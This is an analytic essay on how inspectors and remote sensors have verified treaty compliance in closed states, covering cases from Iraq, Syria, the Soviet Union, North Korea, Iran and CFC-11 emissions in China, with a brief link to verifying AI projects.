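After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required it to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Within months, and with help from defectors, the inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme. At one site Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the equipment. Saddam Hussein remained in power and still controlled the newspapers, so the discovery is evidence that much stronger inspection can expose a large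 programme in a closed state. However, few governments accept such terms unless they have just lost a war.

Iraq still hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for several more years. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Coe and Vaynman say the hidden parts became known only after he defected. They attribute his defection to a family dispute and describe it as a matter of chance.

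The inspectors had discovered that something was wrong with Iraq's declaration before Kamel defected. They had been asking why Iraq imported so much growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Kamel left, Iraq also admitted that it had loaded them into weapons, and it handed over a large collection of documents. His defection helped the inspectors find out how much was wrong with the declaration, but verifiers can't count on a defection like his, which arose from a family quarrel.

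### A state that could not prove it had disarmed

Kamel also told his United Nations interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, and he was largely right. Investigators who searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003 found munitions from before 1991 but no stockpiles. Coe and Vaynman date the suspension of Iraq's weapons programmes to 1996 at the latest, though they add that Saddam planned to resume them once sanctions ended. For about seven years, Iraq was much closer to compliance than the American government believed but failed to prove it.

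Iraq was partly to blame, because in 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons, perhaps to hide how many it had owned. It later had to account for weapons that no longer existed, with incomplete records and a reputation for lying. Inspectors could count what Iraq destroyed in front of them, but for the rest they had to rely on fragments, documents and the testimony of officials who feared Saddam.

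Iraq also blocked inspectors when it had no weapons to protect. Almost all of the obstructed visits involved Saddam's palaces or the Special Security Office, according to Coe and Vaynman. Inspectors had good reason to examine this office because it hid the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. His fear of inspectors was reasonable, since the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

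Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, while some intelligence analysts warned that Saddam might be protecting his regime. A hypothetical example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has weapons. If a state with weapons would block a palace visit 90 per cent of the time and a state without them 10 per cent of the time, a blocked visit should raise the verifier's estimate to 90 per cent. But if a state without weapons would block the visit 80 per cent of the time because its dictator feared a coup, the estimate should rise only to about 53 per cent.

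American analysts made a similar mistake in interpreting a lack of evidence. Coe and Vaynman report that the intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and based this almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at concealment, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts. Their reasoning was sound up to a point, since Iraq had fooled them before, but it meant that finding nothing could never reassure them.

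The most notorious piece of positive evidence was a false account from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed "Curveball", who told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The American government relied heavily on his account, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used it at the Security Council in February 2003. United Nations inspectors then visited the site Curveball had named and found nothing to support his story, but the invasion went ahead the next month. He later admitted that he had made it up. Some defectors exaggerate because they want asylum or hope to bring down a government, and in a closed state outsiders have few independent witnesses against whom to check their accounts.

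A freer Iraq might have avoided the war. Independent reporters and former weapons workers who could speak safely might have confirmed that the stocks were gone, and a foreign government would have found them more believable than Saddam's officials, whose interviews with inspectors in 2002 and 2003 did little to settle the matter. Coe and Vaynman put more weight on inspectors' access. They argue that inspectors could have proved the absence of weapons, and that a permanent and very intrusive inspection would have satisfied the United States. As evidence they cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion and established at modest cost that the weapons were gone.

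A weakness of the comparison is that the Iraq Survey Group worked after Saddam had fallen, when no government could shut it out of the palaces. Inspectors of a sovereign state don't have that freedom. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Iraq could have proved its compliance without a free press, but only by accepting inspections that Saddam thought might get him killed.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

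Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It promised to declare all its chemical weapons and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the chemical convention gives inspectors considerable powers. Wasil and colleagues note that a member can request a "challenge inspection" of another state at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. No government used this power against Syria while Bashar al-Assad was president.

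Verification worked for what Syria declared, even under a dictatorship during a civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of every declared chemical that left the country in 2014. But the inspectors compared the declaration with other evidence and found so many gaps and contradictions that they never accepted it as complete. By May 2026, they had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or that nobody had verified.

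Outsiders also had more direct reasons to suspect Syria. The Assad government attacked civilians with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine was used in Douma in 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the members suspended several of its rights under the convention.

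The inspectors had detected that Syria's declaration was false without finding the weapons it left out. They could compare each section of Syria's answers with samples and earlier statements, but they could not make the government open its archives or take them to the right building.

The fall of Assad in December 2024 changed this. OPCW teams have been visiting Syria since March 2025 with the support of the new authorities, who gave them documents and let them interview people who had worked on the programme. The OPCW has information about more than 100 locations that may have been connected with chemical weapons, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations. Samples from barrels buried at one of them contained chemical warfare agents.

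Inspectors made the largest find that month, when they discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) cites the Syrian mission's count of 54 aerial bombs like those the Assad government used in Latamneh in 2017, and 25 ground-launched munitions like those it used in Ghouta in 2013. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the searches also turned up ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it.

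Syria added chemical munitions to its declaration in June, along with a production facility, two storage sites and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014. The American representative told the Security Council in September that the munitions were empty, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

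The work was still unfinished at the end of November 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that an OPCW team had identified more suspected weapons equipment early that month. The Syrian government said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that had been closed to inspectors. Its delegation was asking for a joint timetable to complete the inspections and destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

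Russia, Assad's former ally, told the Security Council in September that the OPCW could have settled the matter much earlier and had prolonged it for political reasons. That is hard to believe, because the discoveries showed that the inspectors had been right to doubt the declaration.

Nobody has published a count of the people who knew about the chemical weapons Assad's government was hiding. The Syrian authorities had arrested 18 suspects by May 2026, including several former major generals, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Others must have built, moved and guarded the weapons. Some may have talked to foreign intelligence services, but for eleven years nobody's information was enough to lead inspectors to these munitions.

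Evidence can also be lost when a government changes. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to the Aleppo area to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that Syria had reported, but found that they had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Fighting and threats in the region also forced the OPCW to withdraw its staff for some weeks in the spring.

Syria is weaker evidence that verification depends on a free press than it might seem. The new authorities opened the sites to inspectors because they wanted to break with Assad and regain their country's standing, and inspectors would have had that access with or without a free press. Closed governments also sometimes cooperate for their own reasons, as Assad's did with the weapons it chose to declare.

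### Two smaller disclosures

Romania is a similar example on a much smaller scale. In 1992 the government that followed the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu told the IAEA that his scientists had secretly separated some plutonium in the 1980s, and invited inspectors to examine it. The quantity was a minute fraction of the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as significant, so the episode hardly shows that Romania was close to a bomb. But inspectors had been visiting Romania's declared facilities throughout and had missed the plutonium, which shows that small-scale laboratory work could escape the inspections of the time until a new government chose to report it.

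In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons research, revealed in a Moscow newspaper that the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. The Russian authorities arrested him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994. The Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet come into force, so he was not reporting a breach of it, but the secret programme cast doubt on what Moscow had been telling other governments about its chemical weapons.

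Mirzayanov is the only clear whistleblower in these cases. He could disclose the secret at home because Russia by then had newspapers willing to print it. Russia still prosecuted him, which suggests that a press can become free enough to reveal secrets before the country protects the people who disclose them. Few people would want to rely on a freer press without that protection, and Mirzayanov could not have known that the prosecutors would give up.

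### Closed government or weak inspection?

These episodes look like strong evidence that closed states can hide violations. Judging whether they succeeded because they were closed also requires considering how well they were inspected, if at all.

| Hidden activity | Inspection at the time | Approximate duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | None | 17 years from 1975 | Defectors, then a more open Russia |
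| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Declared sites only | A decade | Defeat in war, followed by much wider inspection |
| Iraqi biological weapons after the Gulf War | Wide but obstructed | 4 years | Inspectors' questions and a defector |
| Undeclared Syrian chemical weapons | Declared sites, with little useful access elsewhere | 11 years | Cooperation from a new government |
| Romanian plutonium | Declared sites only | Several years | A report by a new government |

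The longest concealment, that of the Soviet biological weapons programme, happened under a treaty that provided for no inspections in either the Soviet Union or the United States. In 2001 the United States helped keep it that way by rejecting a draft protocol that would have added visits to laboratories, partly because it wanted to protect commercial secrets. The Soviet case therefore doesn't show how much a closed state could have hidden from a serious inspectorate.

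Iraq and Syria come closer to separating the effect of stronger inspection from that of a change of government. Iraq's government stayed in place in 1991, but inspection became far stronger, and a programme that had been hidden for years came to light within months. After Syria's government changed in 2024, inspectors with much the same legal mandate as before found weapons that had eluded them for over a decade. Both changes mattered, but neither case fully isolates the effect of one change. War had weakened Iraq, defectors were helping the inspectors, and foreign armies could threaten to return. Syria's new government brought access, documents and willing witnesses all at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

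Weak inspection is a less convincing explanation for how long Iraq's smaller biological programme stayed hidden. Inspectors had sweeping powers after 1991 and still needed four years and some luck to uncover it. Such a programme requires few people and little space, and its equipment resembles that of an ordinary vaccine plant. Insiders seem to have supplied information that inspectors did not get quickly through access alone, and small AI projects may present the same problem.

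The cases also come from a biased sample, since historians can study only the programmes that somebody exposed. In most of these episodes, the government had fallen, broken up or lost a war by the time the full story came out, and often a successor opened the files. A closed government that kept both its power and its secret would not appear in the table. The durations in the table may therefore understate how long a stable closed state can hide a violation.

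Starting with famous concealments also creates a bias in the other direction, because it leaves out the closed states that kept their promises and those whose violations inspectors caught early. Counting only failures would make inspection in closed states look hopeless. The comparison has to include successful checks on closed states and secrets that open societies kept.

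## Closed states checked by inspectors and instruments

Outsiders have caught closed states breaking their promises without relying on a free press or protected insiders, by using satellites, laboratory samples and air-monitoring stations. Inspectors also watched the Soviet Union destroy an entire class of missiles. But outsiders often learned that something was wrong without learning how much, and both North Korea and Iran kept inspectors away from key sites while important questions were unanswered.

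### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each country could build new early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could also help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and signals collection, known as national technical means.

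In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The building was 10 storeys high and the best satellites of the time could make out objects 10 centimetres across, but construction had gone on for several years before the Americans noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night.

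The photographs showed where the radar was and which way it faced, but not what it was for. The treaty exempted radars that tracked objects in space, and Soviet officials claimed that this was one of them. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists thought the dispute depended on how intent was interpreted. In an internal Soviet note from December 1986, however, Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on arms control, wrote that the radar did contradict the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. George Washington University later published the note.

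Outsiders gradually gained more evidence about the radar. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly printed a picture from a Swedish company that sold satellite images, so readers no longer had to rely on the American government's account, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. Later that year Soviet officials let members of the US Congress tour the site. The American government refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

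No Soviet journalist or whistleblower helped to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, so its discovery is clear evidence that a verifier can detect a large violation in a closed state from outside. Shevardnadze nonetheless used the affair to argue for openness. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar, and said they had needed years to learn the whole truth. An independent parliament or press might have stopped the project before it wasted millions of roubles, or at least ended the false explanations sooner.

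### Missiles counted at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it gave verifiers much more than satellites to check compliance. Soviet governments had long denounced intrusive inspection as espionage, but by July 1987 their negotiators had agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch the missiles being destroyed, and open missile bases to inspectors, according to the US Department of Defense.

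Each side declared its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors from the other side checked the declarations in 1988. The two countries then destroyed the weapons while inspectors watched. The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections at listed sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the limits as 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185.

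Inspectors also kept a permanent watch on one plant in each country that had made missiles, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Federation of American Scientists says up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates of each plant and checked the vehicles that came out. Votkinsk needed watching because it still assembled a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so an SS-20 leaving the plant might have been passed off as the permitted missile.

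According to the American government's International Information Programs, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles by the middle of 1991, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had eliminated 846. The Acronym Institute counts 1,391 inspections between 1988 and 2001. This is the best evidence that at least some commitments can be verified without an open society, since a one-party state gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American officers check.

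By 1987, however, Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to loosen Soviet censorship, and the same reforming leadership accepted the inspections. An earlier Soviet government might have refused the access that made the treaty verifiable. The treaty therefore shows that inspectors can work in a country without a free press, but it is weaker evidence of how often such a country will let them in.

The inspectors could not search the whole Soviet Union either. Some American analysts suspected that it had built more SS-20s than it declared, and visits to listed sites could not show whether they were right. The Soviet Union had also not disclosed that it gave SS-23 missiles to allies in Eastern Europe before the treaty. East Germany disclosed its SS-23s in 1990, after the Berlin Wall fell. Bulgaria, the last country in Eastern Europe to hold missiles of this range, finished destroying them in 2002, according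 to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

The American government worried less about a hidden stock of missiles because the treaty also banned flight tests. Other countries can track a test from a distance, and an army that never fires its missiles gradually loses confidence that they work. A total ban also makes violations easier to prove, because a single sighting is enough, which it would not be if the state were allowed to keep 100 missiles.

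The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in May 2001. In July 2014 the American government accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said he thought Russia had disguised the tests by using a rule that let states test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. He said Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither kind of test looked like a violation on its own, but by his account the two together gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

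Russia denied this and in January 2019 displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister, claiming a maximum range of 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty that August. American intelligence had apparently detected the violation without inspectors or a Russian whistleblower. But the tests began in the late 2000s, and American intelligence took years to work out what they meant. Most of the evidence stayed secret, so the public in other countries had to choose between the two governments' accounts.

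The old inspections might well have missed the new missile, the 9M729, even if they had continued. The company that developed it was based in Yekaterinburg, several hundred kilometres from the permanent inspectors at Votkinsk, and short-notice inspections had covered only listed sites. Inspectors on the ground would, however, have had more chances to ask about the missile.

### North Korea's plutonium

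North Korea in 1992 was far more closed than Gorbachev's Soviet Union. It had no independent newspapers, and few of its citizens could leave. It had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept IAEA inspections until the spring of 1992. In its first declaration that May, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. This was roughly 1 per cent of the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as significant.

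Inspectors visited the laboratory at Yongbyon where the work had taken place. They took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the equipment with cloth to collect dust. Laboratories abroad then measured the isotopes (variants of each element) in the samples.

Two of these isotopes work as a clock. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they separate the plutonium, so the amount present afterwards depends on how long ago they did it. If *r* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, and *t* is the number of years since separation, then approximately

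*r* = e^(0.0485*t*) − 1

The constant 0.0485 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 14.3. The formula assumes that the chemists removed all the americium, and it ignores the americium's much slower decay. It gives a ratio of about 5 per cent one year after separation, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated its plutonium only once, in 1990, samples taken in 1992 should all have had a ratio near 10 per cent. The IAEA instead found plutonium of different ages and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

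A second test compared isotopes rather than dates. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor produces plutonium with a larger share of the isotope plutonium-240. Plutonium from one batch of fuel should therefore have the same mixture of isotopes whether it ends up in the finished product or in the waste. At Yongbyon the mixtures did not match, so the waste had come at least partly from plutonium that the inspectors had never seen.

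These results proved that the declaration was false, or at least badly incomplete. Inspectors could not tell from them how much plutonium was missing, because the age of a speck of dust is the same whether it came from a few grams or several kilograms. To estimate the quantity, they needed to know how much fuel North Korea had removed from its reactor and how much waste it had produced. In February 1993 they asked to visit two sites that American satellite images suggested might hold undeclared waste.

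North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never got the access they had asked for. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting the inspectors set aside the ones they wanted to test. Each rod's position could have helped show how long the fuel had been in the reactor, so mixing the rods destroyed much of the remaining evidence. American intelligence estimated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, based on what the reactor could have produced.

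Inspectors needed only a few months and some dust samples to contradict the North Korean government, which controlled every newspaper and almost every border crossing. The government had cleaned up before they arrived, but it evidently hadn't understood how little material a laboratory would need. This suggests why a cheating state might prefer to keep inspectors away from even its declared sites.

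However, the inspectors had caught North Korea at a site it had declared. Sampling works when someone knows where to sample. Detection also didn't bring compliance. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Iran before and after the loss of access

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including one at Natanz that it described as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, identified Natanz from commercial satellite images as a plant for enriching uranium, a process that can also produce material for bombs. Whether the exiles learned of the site from their own sources in Iran or from a foreign intelligence service is still disputed.

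Building Natanz did not in itself violate the rules that then applied to Iran, which normally required a state to tell the IAEA about a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. To prove a violation, the agency needed evidence that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material. It began looking for that evidence in 2003, with wipes like those it had used in North Korea.

Iran claimed that it had never enriched uranium, even in tests. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed them for months while it renovated the building, but when they took samples in August, they found enriched uranium there too. In October Iran admitted that it had used uranium at the workshop to test centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. It should have reported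 these tests.

Iran said the particles of highly enriched uranium had come into the country on second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency later analysed parts from Pakistan, and in 2005 it concluded that the results tended to support this explanation for most of the contamination. Sampling had exposed undeclared tests, but the particles did not prove that Iran had already made bomb material.

Exiles, image analysts and inspectors each contributed something the others lacked. The Natanz disclosure is evidence that human sources can still matter when a state has no free press, provided they have somewhere safe to speak. It is weaker evidence for protecting whistleblowers at home, which Iran did not do. Foreign intelligence services could also locate sites. In September 2009 the American, British and French governments revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told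 the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew those governments had found it.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, in the chemical form that centrifuges use, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily, and they installed cameras, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously.

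Inspectors also tracked uranium from the mines and mills, and accounted for the main centrifuge parts, to help detect undeclared sites. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges, and failing to hide any one of the three could have exposed the whole project. If inspectors suspected activity at an undeclared site, the agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access.

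The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the nuclear agreement. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept complying at first after the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, but began to exceed the limits as the sanctions intensified. Iran announced the early breaches itself, and the inspectors confirmed them. So for several years the IAEA had good knowledge of the declared nuclear programme of a state that imprisoned journalists, though critics of the agreement still worried about work the inspectors might not see.

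Inspectors lost access in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had let inspectors visit places outside its declared facilities, and closed its centrifuge workshops to them. Since then the agency has not known how many centrifuges Iran has. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material at several locations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

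Just before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). By the agency's usual yardstick, this would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. It also doesn't know exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is, because the war began before inspectors could make their first visit.

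Inspectors returned for a time. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to a statement to the board by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted a resolution demanding information about the uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

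During this period the agency relied on commercial satellite images. It could see damage to buildings, and in early 2026 it noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Analysts could not tell from the images whether the uranium was still there.

The dispute was no closer to a solution by late 2026. In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia and China were likely to block any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr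 in the previous quarter. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran replies that inspectors cannot safely enter bombed sites, and that it will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that at the end of November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, objected that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks. The four Western powers cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

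Iran may well be hiding something, but it also has the motive that Coe and Vaynman describe, because its enemies could use what inspectors learn about the uranium's location to bomb it. A free press would not remove that motive. It might give outsiders a few more clues about where the uranium went, but reporters could not weigh the uranium.

### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that destroy it. One of them is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in making insulating foam. All parties to the protocol had to stop producing it for such uses by 2010, and China reported that it had stopped before then. The protocol relies mainly on governments' own reports and has no inspectors like the IAEA's.

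Scientists can measure CFC-11 in the air far from any factory. The gas breaks down slowly, over about half a century, so its concentration should have been falling at a predictable rate as old foam and equipment released what remained. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline slowed by about half after 2012, and calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

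The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues considered whether old buildings or a change in the winds could explain the results, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

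To find out where CFC-11 emissions had risen, Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China*, 2019). Both stations recorded brief peaks when the wind brought polluted air. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best reproduced the peaks. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

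This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest might have come from other parts of China or other countries, but too few stations were close enough to identify the source. Jeju and Hateruma happened to be downwind of the factories responsible, and a violator in a region without stations might have gone unidentified for longer.

Measurements of the air also couldn't show who was using the gas or why. Buckley and Fountain (2018) reported in The New York Times that small manufacturers in Shandong were using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to speak to foam makers and their suppliers. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) gave evidence that 18 companies in 10 provinces had used CFC-11. These findings came out before Rigby and colleagues had mapped the emissions, so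 the human sources were faster and more specific, although they could not measure the total.

The Chinese government inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. In a second paper, published in 2021, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly the level of 2008–2012. Measurements from stations in the region showed that emissions from eastern China had also returned to earlier levels. Scientists could therefore use the same instruments that had detected the violation to confirm that it had largely stopped, which newspaper reporting could not have done.

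There is no good evidence that the Chinese government had ordered the production, so it would be wrong to treat this as a case of outsiders defeating a state's concealment. Private firms were breaking Chinese law to save money, and the government had reasons to stop them once the violation became embarrassing. A secret state programme would have had guards and perhaps filters, and its workers would have been less willing to talk to visitors. The quantities were also enormous, whereas a plant that leaked a few tonnes a year would have gone unnoticed among the tens of thousands of tonnes that old foam was still releasing.

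### Official figures against independent measurements

Individual cases don't show how often closed governments misreport. Two statistical studies give a rough idea by comparing official figures with measurements that were harder for officials to alter.

China's central government used to judge local officials partly by their air quality, while relying on pollution figures those officials supplied. From 2012 it replaced the old reporting system with automated monitors that sent readings straight to the national authorities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the change. The monitors were automated on different days in different places, which in effect provided 654 separate tests. There was no reason for real pollution to jump on exactly those days, so a sudden jump in the readings would suggest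 that the old figures were too low.

Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Underreporting was worse in poorer cities. After the change, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, presumably because they had learned how dirty the air was.

The study's design provides strong evidence that the old system's figures were misleading, but it can't separate deliberate falsification from poor measurement at each station. Local officials could also still tamper with the figures after automation. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted several who had interfered with the monitors, including by stuffing cotton gauze into the air intakes. And the central government wanted accurate figures, so the study shows what instruments can do when the highest authority supports them. A government that wanted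 to deceive a foreign verifier would not install them so readily, or leave them alone afterwards.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked at governments' claims about their own economies. He compared official gross domestic product with the amount of light that satellites recorded at night, for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Richer places generally produce more light, and a government can't easily fake the lights of a whole country. In simplified form, his test is

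ln *Y* = *a* + *b* ln *L* + *c*(*A* × ln *L*) + other factors

where *Y* is reported output, *L* is light and *A* is how authoritarian the government is, based on the ratings of the American organisation Freedom House. If democracies and autocracies reported equally honestly, and light tracked output in the same way in both, *c* would be zero. Martinez found that it was positive. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported output when the government was more authoritarian.

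He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent. At that rate, an economy that grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent. The overstatement was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate, and in parts of the accounts that depend on government information and are hard for others to check.

Another explanation is that autocracies differ in some innocent way, such as in their industries or towns, that changes how light relates to output. Martinez tested many such differences and the gap remained, but he couldn't exclude every possibility. Night lights also can't prove that a particular government lied in a particular year, which a treaty verifier would need to do. They can only reveal a bias across a large group of countries.

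The study supports both sides of the argument over openness. If unelected governments exaggerate more, a verifier has reason to trust their declarations less, and a free press or an independent statistics office might well be what keeps other governments honest. But a verifier with its own measurements can detect the exaggeration without either institution.

### Traces, access and control of the sensor

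Verification succeeded where the forbidden activity left a physical trace that the state could not easily suppress. A radar has to be large and face the part of the sky it covers, plutonium-241 decays at a rate no government can change, and foam makers cannot keep CFC-11 from escaping into the atmosphere. How much of this record applies to AI projects will depend largely on whether they leave comparable traces.

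A trace is useful only if the verifier can measure it with an instrument the inspected state doesn't control. The satellites over Siberia and the stations on Jeju and Hateruma operated without permission from the governments they exposed. North Korea had to let inspectors in, but its officials couldn't change the results once the samples had left the country. The cameras inside Iranian plants gave excellent information but were more vulnerable, because they could run only as long as Iran allowed.

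Remote sensors and inspectors therefore fail in different ways. A state can't revoke a satellite's access, but the satellite may be unable to see inside a tunnel or establish the purpose of a building. Inspectors can do both, but only where the government lets them in. North Korea refused to show them the suspected waste sites, and Iraq obstructed inspectors for years even after losing a war. Inspectors who lose access can still tell other governments that they can no longer confirm the state's compliance. That warning is useful, but it doesn't show whether the state is cheating.

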